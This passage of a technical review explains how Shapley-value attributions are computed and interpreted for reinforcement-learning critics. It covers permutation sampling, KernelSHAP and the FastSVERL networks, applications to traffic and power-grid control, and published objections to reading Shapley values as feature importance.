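The direct way to compute attributions for one state is to average the critic's estimates for each of the $2^n$ coalitions of its $n$ features. Beechey and Şimşek give the computational complexity as $2^n$ times the number of states.

| Game | Features | Coalitions | States | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind, two-letter codes, two guesses | 8 | 256 | 53 | 13,568 |
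| Minesweeper, 4 × 4 board | 16 | 65,536 | about 175,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Mastermind, four-letter codes, six guesses | 36 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.9 × 10²² |

At a billion additions per second, the Minesweeper calculation takes about 11 seconds and the last one about 600,000 years. For the prediction game, the same work can cover every state at once, because grouping the states by their known values gives a coalition's average for all of them in a single pass. Even so, Beechey and colleagues describe the Minesweeper game as at the limit of what can feasibly be computed exactly.

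### Sampling orders of arrival

The Shapley value is an average over all orders in which the features could arrive, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate of it. For a critic and a state $s$, the procedure is:

1. Shuffle the features into a random order and start from the baseline $v(\emptyset)$.
2. Add the features to the coalition in that order, computing the coalition's value after each arrival.
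3. Credit each feature with the change in value when it arrives.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's changes.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits the general version of this method to Castro and colleagues in 2009, although Mann and Shapley had sampled orders in 1960 to study voting in the US electoral college. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) notes that each order of $n$ features needs only $n+1$ coalition values, which give a marginal contribution for every feature. A hundred orders of 36 features therefore need 3,700 values, while the exact calculation needs 69 billion. The estimate is unbiased, and halving its typical error takes four times as many orders.

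With interventional removal, one can estimate the coalition values by drawing a single logged state for each order of the features, overwriting its features one by one with those of $s$, and calling the critic after each change. With conditional removal, each coalition needs its own average over states that match $s$ on that coalition's features.

How many orders are enough? *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) derives a bound for a different use of Shapley values, pricing training data, but the argument holds for any game. If the coalition values span a range $r$, every attribution is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ once the number of orders $T$ satisfies

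$$T \ge \frac{2r^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

With 36 features and a range of 10 points, 1,455 sampled orders guarantee errors below 1 point with 95% confidence. Errors below 0.1 points require about 145,000 orders. The required number of orders grows only logarithmically with the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. This bound is a worst case and assumes exact coalition values.

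The attributions from even one sampled order add up to the correct total, however poor they are individually, so their sum can't be used to check whether the sample is large enough. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows in a proof about sampled orders that the changes along a single order telescope, meaning that the intermediate values cancel and leave only the full value minus the baseline.

Following each sampled order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. If features interact only in pairs, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values, because each feature in a pair comes first in exactly one of the two orders. The dice game has only two features, so one order and its reverse are enough. Mitchell and colleagues also developed ways to spread the sampled orders more evenly, which gave lower errors than existing methods for the same number of evaluations.

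### Fitting an additive model

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It approximates the game by a baseline plus one number $\beta_i$ for each known feature, and chooses these numbers to minimise

$$\sum_{0<|C|<n} w(C)\Big(v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in C}\beta_i\Big)^2, \qquad w(C) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)},$$

subject to $\sum_i \beta_i = V(s) - v(\emptyset)$. With these weights, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. To approximate them for a critic:

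1. Compute the baseline and the critic's estimate $V(s)$.
2. Draw coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to $w(C)$.
3. Compute the value of each sampled coalition under the chosen removal rule.
4. Fit the $\beta_i$ by least squares under the constraint. The sampling has already applied the weights, so every draw counts equally.

The dice state (3,6) has only two coalitions besides the empty and full ones, and they have equal weights. The 3 alone changes the average estimate by −0.21, and the 6 alone by +0.24. These add up to 0.03, but the attributions must sum to 0.01, so the fit lowers each by 0.01. The results, −0.22 and +0.23, are the Shapley values found earlier.

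The weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With 16 features, the sampler draws a coalition of one feature more than four times as often as a coalition of eight. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, which is equivalent to imposing the constraint. According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), implementations can use a large constant such as a million in place of infinity. The paper also notes that the method is efficient because every sampled coalition helps to estimate every feature's attribution.

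It isn't clear whether KernelSHAP is unbiased, because it uses the same random coalitions to estimate two parts of its solution and then multiplies them together. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) built a provably unbiased version by computing one of these parts exactly. Across 250 runs on a prediction from census data, the original had almost no bias and much less variance than the unbiased version, so they recommend the original. They also recommend pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, and they use the estimated variance to forecast how many more samples a given accuracy will need.

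The same regression also works with conditional averages, as in the package that *shapr* (2025) describes.

### FastSVERL

Both procedures must start from scratch for each state and whenever the policy changes. FastSVERL (Beechey and Şimşek, NeurIPS 2025) instead trains neural networks to learn the attributions for all states together. It adapts FastSHAP (2021), which takes the same approach to supervised models.

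For value estimates, FastSVERL uses two networks. One, which we can call the coalition network, learns the coalition values. In each training step, it receives a state the agent has visited, with a random subset of features replaced by a code for "missing", and tries to predict the critic's estimate for the full state. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,C}\Big[\big(V(s) - \hat v(s_C)\big)^2\Big].$$

The critic does not change, unlike in masked training of the agent. In theory the code can be any number that no feature takes, but Beechey and Şimşek found that very large numbers made training unstable, so they chose values closer to the normal range.

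This loss cannot reach zero. When the coalition network is given only a 3 on the first die, the critic's estimate could be 0.36, 0.50 or 0.67, depending on the other die. The network outputs a single value for all these states, and the squared error is smallest when that value is the average of the critic's estimates, 0.45, which is the coalition value the network is meant to learn. If training picks the four coalitions of the dice game equally often, even a perfect network has a loss of about 0.037.

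The attribution network takes a complete state and outputs one number per feature. It minimises the KernelSHAP error, averaged over the states the agent visits, with the coalition network supplying the values. Nothing forces its outputs $\hat\phi_i$ to have the correct sum, so a final correction shares the discrepancy equally:

$$\phi_i = \hat\phi_i + \frac1n\Big(V(s) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j}\hat\phi_j\Big).$$

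In the parliament with a simple majority, the best fit without the constraint gives each party 0.4, for a total of 1.2. The correction subtracts a third of the 0.2 excess from each party's value, which gives the correct value of 1/3. Splitting the excess equally is exactly right here because the KernelSHAP weights depend only on a coalition's size, not on which features it contains.

The correction helps less when the network is simply wrong. If it overestimates one of 36 attributions by 0.36 and gets the others right, the correction subtracts 0.01 from every feature. The overestimated attribution is then still 0.35 too high, and a feature whose true attribution is zero gets −0.01. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the method gives exact attributions for every state the agent visits if both networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible parameters. They do not bound the error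 when training falls short of this.

### Outcome explanations need another network

The coalition network for value estimates can use the critic's output as its training target. The outcome game has no such target, so it needs a separate estimate of the return for each combination of a state and a coalition. Even the smallest Mastermind game has 13,568 combinations.

FastSVERL learns all of them with one value function, $V(s \mid s_e, C)$, where $s$ is the agent's current state, $s_e$ is the state to be explained and $C$ is the coalition. The two states have to be separate inputs because the agent lacks features only in $s_e$, but its return depends on everything that happens afterwards. The update rule resembles the one for an ordinary critic:

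$$V(s \mid s_e, C) \;\leftarrow\; \text{towards}\;\; r + \gamma V(s' \mid s_e, C).$$

To collect data, the agent plays under a modified policy. At each step, the program draws a state $s_e$ and a feature subset $C$. If the agent is in $s_e$, it follows the averaged policy, which a separate behaviour network supplies. Otherwise it acts as usual. In a large game the agent will seldom be in the drawn state, so few transitions show it acting with features missing. The alternative is to learn an action-value function $Q(s,a \mid s_e, C)$ from stored data and average it over the modified policy's actions. This needs no new play, but works only if the stored data cover the relevant states. Beechey and Şimşek offer no convergence proof for either version, because deep reinforcement learning generally lacks such proofs.

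### How accurate are the networks?

Beechey and Şimşek name their Mastermind games by code length, number of guesses and number of letters. In the smallest, Mastermind-222, exact values can be computed for all three types of explanation. The behaviour network, the outcome value function and the outcome attributions all reached mean squared errors below 0.01, averaged over all states and features in 20 runs. This means a typical error below about 0.1, which is modest given that returns in this game lie between −2 and 1, though errors could still be larger in a few states. Learning the outcome values from stored data was faster than learning them from newly collected data.

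The prediction networks also reached low errors, here and in Mastermind-333, which has 15 features and more than 100,000 states. Mastermind-333 was the largest game in which exact prediction and behaviour attributions were practical to compute.

Errors in one network carry over to the next. In all these tests, the attribution network was less accurate when it learned from approximate coalition values instead of exact ones. In the dice game, suppose the coalition network gives 0.80 instead of 0.90 when only the 6 is known. The attributions for (3,6) then change from −0.22 and +0.23 to −0.17 and +0.18, even if the attribution network makes no error of its own. Each attribution is off by half the original error, in opposite directions, so their sum is still correct. The $2\delta$ limit given earlier for ManifoldShap applies here too, where $\delta$ is the largest error in any coalition value.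 Errors can also enter outcome explanations through the behaviour network, because its mistakes change the actions whose returns the outcome value function learns.

To study how the amount of computation grows, Beechey and Şimşek used Hypercube, a gridworld with $n$ dimensions and $l$ squares along each side. It has $n$ features and $l^n$ states, so one can vary the two separately. For example, 64 states could be an 8 × 8 grid or a six-dimensional cube with two squares per side. They counted the training updates needed to bring the loss down to 0.01. With the number of features fixed, the count grew roughly as a power of the number of states. Adding features without changing the number of states made little difference. The results were similar for behaviour and prediction. The small effect of extra features is encouraging because the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of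 features. But adding a feature to a real task usually multiplies the number of states as well.

### Convergence in games too large to check

The three largest Mastermind games have codes of four letters from a three-letter alphabet. Exact attributions can't feasibly be computed for these games, so Beechey and Şimşek report only whether training stabilised. Their main text covers behaviour, and the table gives the prediction results from their appendix, averaged over 10 runs.

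| Game | Features | States, at least | Coalition network: updates, final loss | Attribution network: updates, final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind-443 | 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 1.08 million, 0.254 | 0.60 million, 0.157 |
| Mastermind-453 | 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.07 million, 0.274 | 0.59 million, 0.177 |
| Mastermind-463 | 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 0.99 million, 0.033 | 0.92 million, 0.170 |

The behaviour networks took about as many updates with 2.8 × 10¹¹ states as with 4.3 × 10⁷, at 1.1 to 1.3 million for coalition values and 0.7 to 0.8 million for attributions. In Hypercube, more states meant more updates, but training there had to reach a fixed loss, whereas here it only had to stop improving. Even if each update used 1,000 new states, the networks would have seen less than half a percent of the states in the largest game. Their accuracy on the rest depends on how well they generalise, which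 these figures do not measure.

The final losses don't measure it either. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that the coalition network's loss should settle above zero, but they say a loss of zero for the attribution network would indicate that it has learned to explain the coalition network. In most games, zero is impossible even with perfect attributions, because a sum of separate contributions cannot reproduce interactions between features. In the parliament, the best possible loss is 0.10. The 0.17 in the last row of the table could therefore be mostly interaction, mostly error or some of each. The coalition network's loss is about eight times lower in the largest game than in the other two, which Beechey and Şimşek do not explain.

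Beechey and Şimşek also examine one position from Mastermind-463, in which the agent correctly guesses CCCB. The behaviour attributions are large for its second, third and fourth guesses and neutral for the first guess and the empty rows. They call this pattern logical because the later guesses show that the code contains one B and three Cs, which makes the first guess redundant. But those guesses leave two possible codes, CCCB and CCBC, and only the clue to the first guess, AACA, rules out CCBC. The neutral attribution could still be correct, because the agent chose its later guesses after seeing that clue and they may already reveal what it was. It could also be an approximation error, and telling which would require exact values.

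### Old data and a changing agent

As with behaviour, weighting the states in an old replay buffer made the coalition network for value estimates more accurate in Mastermind-222, but fresh data worked better. The weights are ratios of action probabilities, and the results depend on how they are processed. In a gridworld with 7 states, the raw weights gave worse results than no weights, but dividing them by their sum within each training batch gave better results than no weights. Capping extreme weights, a common way to reduce variance, made the results worse, and tighter caps made them worse than looser ones did.

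Shapley values can also explain an agent while it is still learning. In Mastermind-222, Beechey and Şimşek trained the agent and the explanation networks together, with 1, 2, 10 or 50 explanation updates per agent update. The error of the prediction attributions was low at first, because an untrained agent's estimates hardly depend on the features and an untrained attribution network outputs numbers near zero. With 1 or 2 explanation updates, the error spiked when the agent's return rose sharply, because the explanation networks still reflected the previous policy. With 10 or 50, it stayed relatively low throughout. Keeping explanations current can therefore take many more updates than training the agent. In the small gridworld, however, the error of the behaviour attributions was already low, and the ratio made little difference.

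### Replacing the coalition network with single samples

Training the coalition network takes about half of the computation. Beechey and Şimşek propose a variant without this network. Each time the attribution network requires the value of a coalition $C$, the program picks one stored state $s'$ that matches $s$ on the features in $C$ and uses the critic's estimate $V(s')$ as that value.

A single estimate is a poor substitute for an average, but the errors cancel over many updates. Let $g$ be the attribution network's prediction for the coalition, the baseline plus the attributions of its features. Then

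$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(s') - g)^2\big] = \big(v_s(C) - g\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big).$$

The variance does not depend on $g$, so the same attributions minimise the loss whether training uses single samples or exact coalition values, although single samples make the training steps noisier.

In the behaviour test on Mastermind-222, this variant finished before the two-network version had begun to train its attribution network. It roughly halved total training and was as accurate as training with exact coalition values. According to the appendix, it also trains faster and inherits no error when explaining value estimates, in games of up to 15 features. For outcome explanations, it saved little time because learning the returns takes the most time.

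The variant depends on finding stored states that match $s$. If the only match is $s$ itself, the network learns the equal split described earlier. Beechey and Şimşek did not report results for the variant on the three largest games, where matches for large coalitions would be harder to find.

### Independent evidence

All these results come from Beechey and Şimşek, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. Commenting on FastSVERL in 2026, Rachum and colleagues noted that sharing computation across states introduces approximation error, but did not measure it. The later method by Qian and colleagues explains the policy's output, so its results do not test FastSVERL's value attributions.

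Beechey and Şimşek did not tune their settings, compare FastSVERL with permutation sampling or KernelSHAP, or record how long the experiments took. For a handful of states, sampling may well take less computation than two million training updates, and it also provides a way to estimate the error. FastSVERL has the advantage when there are thousands of states to explain or the policy keeps changing. One can then check the network's attributions by sampling many orders for a few states. If both methods use the coalition network's values, this checks only the attribution network. Averaging the critic's estimates over matching states in the log would also check the coalition values, where there are enough matches.

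## Reading the attributions in practice

Most published applications of SHAP to value functions come from control engineering, where people want to know why a controller acted as it did. The attributions describe the controller's value estimates, so explaining its actions requires a further step.

### Power grids and traffic lights

After a fault on an electricity grid, an emergency controller may have to disconnect some customers so that the voltage recovers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied DeepSHAP to such a controller in *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*. Beechey and colleagues report that they used it to explain the state-value function. If so, a large negative attribution for a low voltage reading helps to explain why the value estimate is low, but it does not show that the reading led the controller to disconnect anyone.

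In *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021) combined SHAP with deep Q-learning and presented the result as an explanation of the policy that shows each feature's impact on each action. But a deep Q-network outputs estimated returns, which the policy only compares to choose an action, so Beechey and colleagues (2025) list this work among the studies that analyse a value function.

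A made-up junction shows why the difference matters. Let $n$ and $e$ be the lengths of the north–south and east–west queues, and $c$ the congestion on the roads that lead away. Each averages 5, and they vary independently. Suppose the critic has learned

$$Q(\text{north–south green}) = -n - 2e - 3c, \qquad Q(\text{east–west green}) = -2n - e - 3c.$$

With $n = 9$, $e = 5$ and $c = 8$, the values are −43 and −47, so the agent gives north–south the green light.

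| Feature | Attribution for north–south green | Attribution for east–west green | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North–south queue | −4 | −8 | +4 |
| East–west queue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Congestion | −9 | −9 | 0 |

Only the last column can be read as an explanation of the policy. Congestion has the largest attribution for both actions but does not affect the choice between them. The long north–south queue is the only reason for the green light, yet its attribution for that action is negative.

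Schreiber and colleagues also report that their controller improved travel time by 21.49%, waiting time by 27.97% and speed by 20.87% compared with fixed-time signals. These gains are evidence about the controller but not about the explanation, which could be right or wrong however well the controller performs.

A related dissertation, *Aprendizado por reforço profundo explicável* (Portuguese for "explainable deep reinforcement learning"), trained Q-functions for traffic lights with a neural network and with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It also interprets the SHAP values as explaining the policy. It criticises the previous state of the art for failing to relate some sensors to the chosen action intuitively, and for needing several figures to show how the state affects the action. When the output is a set of action values, a single plot of the difference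 between the two best actions would show this effect.

Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, used networks that select the phase of the traffic lights. According to Beechey and colleagues, the study explained a different output, the action probabilities, which do concern the agent's choices. They criticize it for not specifying the reference distribution.

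The choice of background states also matters in *Optimizing Deep Q-Learning Experience Replay with SHAP Explanations*, where Sullivan and Longo look for the smallest replay buffer an agent can manage with. They draw the data for their SHAP heatmaps from the buffer. If those states also serve as the background, changing the buffer's size changes the attributions even if the network stays the same, so heatmaps for different buffer sizes are comparable only if they all use the same background states.

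Traffic control remains a popular application. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) starts from the concern that deep reinforcement learning is a black box in safety-critical infrastructure. Reproducing or comparing such studies requires knowing which output was explained and which background states, explainer and settings were used. The code repository for Schreiber's traffic research, ramos-ai's *Explainable DeepRL Traffic Lights*, specifies exact versions of numpy, TensorFlow and several other packages, but its requirements list omits SHAP.

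### Does SHAP always treat features as independent?

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues wrote that the earlier studies implicitly assumed independent features because "SHAP implements only off-manifold approximations". That claim about SHAP is too broad, because the package's documentation describes two exceptions, both available before 2023.

SHAP's linear explainer has a setting that accounts for correlations between features, but its default is interventional. The tree explainer has a "path-dependent" setting that needs no background data. With this setting, when a tree splits on a missing feature, the explainer follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went down each.

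Path-dependent averages are partly conditional. In the road-sign example, suppose a tree splits first on the direction and then on the distance. If the distance is missing, the tree follows the known direction and averages over the distances that occurred with it, which is a conditional average. If the direction is missing, the tree averages over both directions in their overall proportions, regardless of the known distance, which is an interventional average. If the tree splits only on the distance, the direction always gets zero credit, whereas the prediction game would give it half.

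Beechey and colleagues' conclusion still holds for most critics. Neural networks need other explainers, such as KernelSHAP or DeepSHAP, which use interventional removal. The exception could apply to the XGBoost critic in the traffic dissertation, because the tree explainer uses the path-dependent setting when the user supplies no background data.

### A hypothesis about Minesweeper

Even when attributions are correct, readers may have to guess why they came out as they did. Beechey and colleagues give an example from Minesweeper, played on a 4 × 4 board with two hidden mines. The features are the 16 squares, each of which shows either a number or that it is unopened. In one position, both mined squares had negative outcome attributions, meaning that seeing them lowered the agent's expected return. The agent could see only that these squares were unopened, not that they held mines. Beechey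 and colleagues guessed that seeing that a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, which here would set off a mine.

To check this, they computed a second set of attributions, this time for the agent's probability of opening each square. As they had guessed, every unopened square contributed positively to the probability that the agent would open it.

This test was weaker than it looks, because the rules of the game guarantee the sign. The agent never opens a square that is already open, so for any coalition $C$ and any square $k$,

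$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S, \text{open } k) \mid s_C\big] = \mathbb{P}(k \text{ unopened} \mid s_C)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S, \text{open } k) \mid s_C,\, k \text{ unopened}\big].$$

The first factor on the right is at most 1, so learning that $k$ is unopened never lowers the probability of opening it, regardless of whether the square is mined or how good the agent is.

The guess also fails as a general rule. In the preceding position, one of the same mined squares contributes positively to the probability that the agent will open it, but its outcome attribution is not negative. Beechey and colleagues explain that seeing this square unopened raises the probability of the best move much more than the probability of opening the mine.

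A more demanding test would use the formula that links outcome attributions to behaviour attributions. Opened squares stay open, so the agent never returns to a position. The formula is therefore exact, provided that the behaviour attributions use the same rescaled probabilities of legal moves as the outcome game. In the 2025 version of the game, the only reward is −1 for hitting a mine. If the agent makes no mistakes after a safe move, each square's outcome attribution is the negative of its contribution to the probability of hitting a mine. Splitting that probability between the two mines would show whether a mined square makes the agent more likely to open that square or the other mined one.

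### A story for the wrong numbers

The agent in the Taxi game loses 10 points if it tries to pick up or drop off its passenger in the wrong place. For a state in which the passenger was still waiting, the 2023 paper reported that the taxi's $y$-coordinate contributed much more to performance than its $x$-coordinate. It explained that knowing $y$ keeps an agent that knows it is in the passenger's column from trying to pick up the passenger before reaching the right row.

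The contributions of $x$ and $y$ had been swapped by accident. Beechey and colleagues published corrected results in 2025, in which $x$ contributes more than $y$. They write that the earlier discussion was "not entirely incorrect", but considered only some of the interactions between features.

The story describes a real effect, but only for coalitions that already contain $x$ when $y$ joins. With four features, $y$'s contribution to the coalition that contains only $x$ has a weight of $1!\,2!/4! = 1/12$, and all the coalitions that contain $x$ together have only half of the total weight. The story can therefore be true whichever of the two features ranks higher.

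The 2023 paper explained a second Taxi state, with the passenger on board, in much the same way. Neither explanation gave reason to doubt the attributions. Analysts can guard against this by writing down, before looking at the attributions, which features should rank highest and what result would count against the explanation.

### Objections to Shapley values as importance

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues, argues that Shapley values do not suit the purpose people use them for. Part of the argument is that conditional and interventional removal both have problems. Critics are also concerned about redundant features and interactions.

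Agent designers often describe the same fact twice, for instance as a position and a distance. Suppose the road signs show the distance in both miles and kilometres. Under conditional removal, any one of the three features identifies the sign, so at the first sign each gets a third of the −0.5. The two distances together get two thirds of the credit instead of half, although the second distance adds no information. Treating them as a single player restores the equal split with the direction. The 2023 SVERL paper suggests grouping features this way for agents with thousands of them, to save computation and make the results easier to read. Under interventional removal, the kilometres get zero if the critic ignores them.

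Interactions are a harder problem to fix because an attribution gives each feature only one number. Suppose an agent has a red or blue key and faces a red or blue door, with all four combinations equally common. One critic outputs 10 if the colours match and 0 if they do not. Another outputs 10 if both are red, 5 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. Both critics have an average output of 5. When the key and door are both red, both critics output 10, and the key and door each get an attribution of +2.5. Yet if only the door were blue, the first critic would output 0 and the second 5. The coalition values show this difference, because knowing only that the key is red leaves the first critic's average at 5 but raises the second's to 7.5. With few features, one can print the coalition values next to the attributions.

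*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, shows that this kind of failure is general. Its theorems cover attribution methods that satisfy efficiency and linearity, including SHAP, applied to model classes rich enough to contain functions of very different shapes, such as neural networks. In the worst case, a user who relies on an attribution to infer how the model responds to changes near the input, for example whether a slightly higher value of a feature would raise the output, does no better than random guessing.

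A critic with a single feature, speed, is enough to see why. The speed takes the values 1 to 5 equally often.

| Speed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First critic's estimate | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Second critic's estimate | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Both critics' estimates average 6 over the five speeds and equal 8 at speed 4, so the speed's attribution there is +2 for both. Yet going faster raises the first critic's estimate and lowers the second's. Changing the removal rule would not make the attributions differ, because with one feature every rule averages over the same five speeds.

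The objection applies in full to neural critics, because little is known in advance about their shape. The usual reply is that the theorems describe the worst case and that a user may know more about the model. This is true of a linear critic with independent features, where the sign of an attribution gives the direction of the effect once one knows whether the feature is above or below its mean. The objection applies only when attributions are used to predict what happens if a feature changes. In the prediction game, an attribution measures how much an observer learns about the estimate from the speed, and +2 is correct for both critics. To find out what happens at speed 5, one can set the speed to 5 and call the critic, provided its training could have covered the resulting state.

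Huang and Marques-Silva define relevance logically in *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024). A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values fixes the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They construct small classifiers in which irrelevant features have larger Shapley values than relevant ones, and some relevant features have a Shapley value of zero.

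The same can happen with a critic. Suppose a delivery robot is either docked at its charger or not, and its battery is either full or low, with all four combinations equally common. A docked robot always charges fully before it leaves, so its value is 6 whatever its battery shows. Away from the dock, the value is 8 with a full battery and 0 with a low one. Now take a docked robot with a full battery. Being docked is sufficient to fix the estimate at 6, while a full battery is not, so only the dock is relevant. The average is 5 with nothing known, 6 with the dock known and 7 with the battery known. Hence

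$$\phi_{\text{dock}} = \tfrac12\big[(6-5) + (6-7)\big] = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{battery}} = \tfrac12\big[(7-5) + (6-6)\big] = +1.$$

The irrelevant feature gets all the credit. The features are independent, so conditional and interventional removal give the same result.

These numbers can be defended as a measure of how an observer should revise the estimate as each feature is revealed. An observer who does not know where the robot is should raise the estimate on learning that its battery is full, and the battery comes first in half of the orders in which the features can be revealed. The logical definition also has a weakness, because a single exception, however rare, stops a set from being sufficient. Still, a large attribution does not mean that the estimate depends on that feature in this state, although SHAP plots are commonly read that way. In this example, changing the battery would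 leave the estimate at 6.

### Tests a reader can run

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) reviews qualitative and quantitative ways of assessing explanations. Quantitative tests are easy to build for value functions because exact answers can be computed in small environments.

The dice game is useful here because its results also show which settings a program used. For (3,6), attributions of −0.22 and +0.23 indicate that the program used conditional averages over the trained agent's experience, −0.20 and +0.21 indicate interventional averages, and −0.14 and +0.26 indicate that it used opening rolls as the reference. A baseline of 0.44 instead of 0.66 suggests that the program included terminal states.

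The expected attributions have to come from the definition of the game being tested. Beechey and colleagues judge several of their examples by human intuition. By that standard, both coordinates in the two-column gridworld should get zero. This is correct for the outcome game, but a program that returned zero for $y$ in the prediction game would be faulty.

In larger environments, where the exact attributions are unknown, one can test the computation by adding a simple term to the critic's output, such as 1 point whenever a chosen feature has a chosen value, and computing the attributions again. By linearity, they must change by exactly the attributions of the added term, which are easy to calculate. For example, if the dice critic gets an extra point whenever the second die shows a 6, interventional removal should add 0.76 to that die's attribution in (3,6) and leave the first die's unchanged.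 Conditional removal should add 0.78 to the second die's attribution and subtract 0.02 from the first's. The test works however complicated the original critic is, but both runs must use the same background states and, if they use sampling, the same random draws. It does not check whether the chosen removal rule suits the user's question.

Comparing removal rules is also useful on a real critic. Large differences between conditional and interventional attributions are a sign of dependent features, and averaging the two sets would produce numbers that measure neither quantity. Agreement is somewhat reassuring, but a reader can still misinterpret an attribution on which both rules agree, as the docked robot shows.

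Training a second critic on the same policy from a different random starting point helps show whether the attributions reflect the task or only one network. If the two critics give the same value estimates but different attributions, as the two road-sign critics did, each set of attributions describes a particular network. The attributions may still help someone debug that network, but they should not be used to support claims about the environment.

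### Studies with people

Computational tests cannot show whether people draw correct conclusions from a list of attributions. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues called for research on how to present Shapley values and how to evaluate what readers infer from them. Two years later, they were still calling for user studies based on actual use cases. They did not test their explanations on users in either SVERL paper.

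The closest evidence comes from other kinds of explanation. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 participants watched an agent play a strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of the input, some saw bars that split the agent's value estimates by type of reward, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither, but they also needed much more mental effort. A Shapley explanation of 16 squares for each of several actions could easily take even more effort.

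A study of value attributions could ask participants to predict the critic's estimates for new states, since those estimates are what the prediction game explains. The Taxi error is a reason to include a control group that receives the same numbers with the feature names shuffled. If that group found its explanations just as convincing, participants' satisfaction would not show whether the attributions had helped them.
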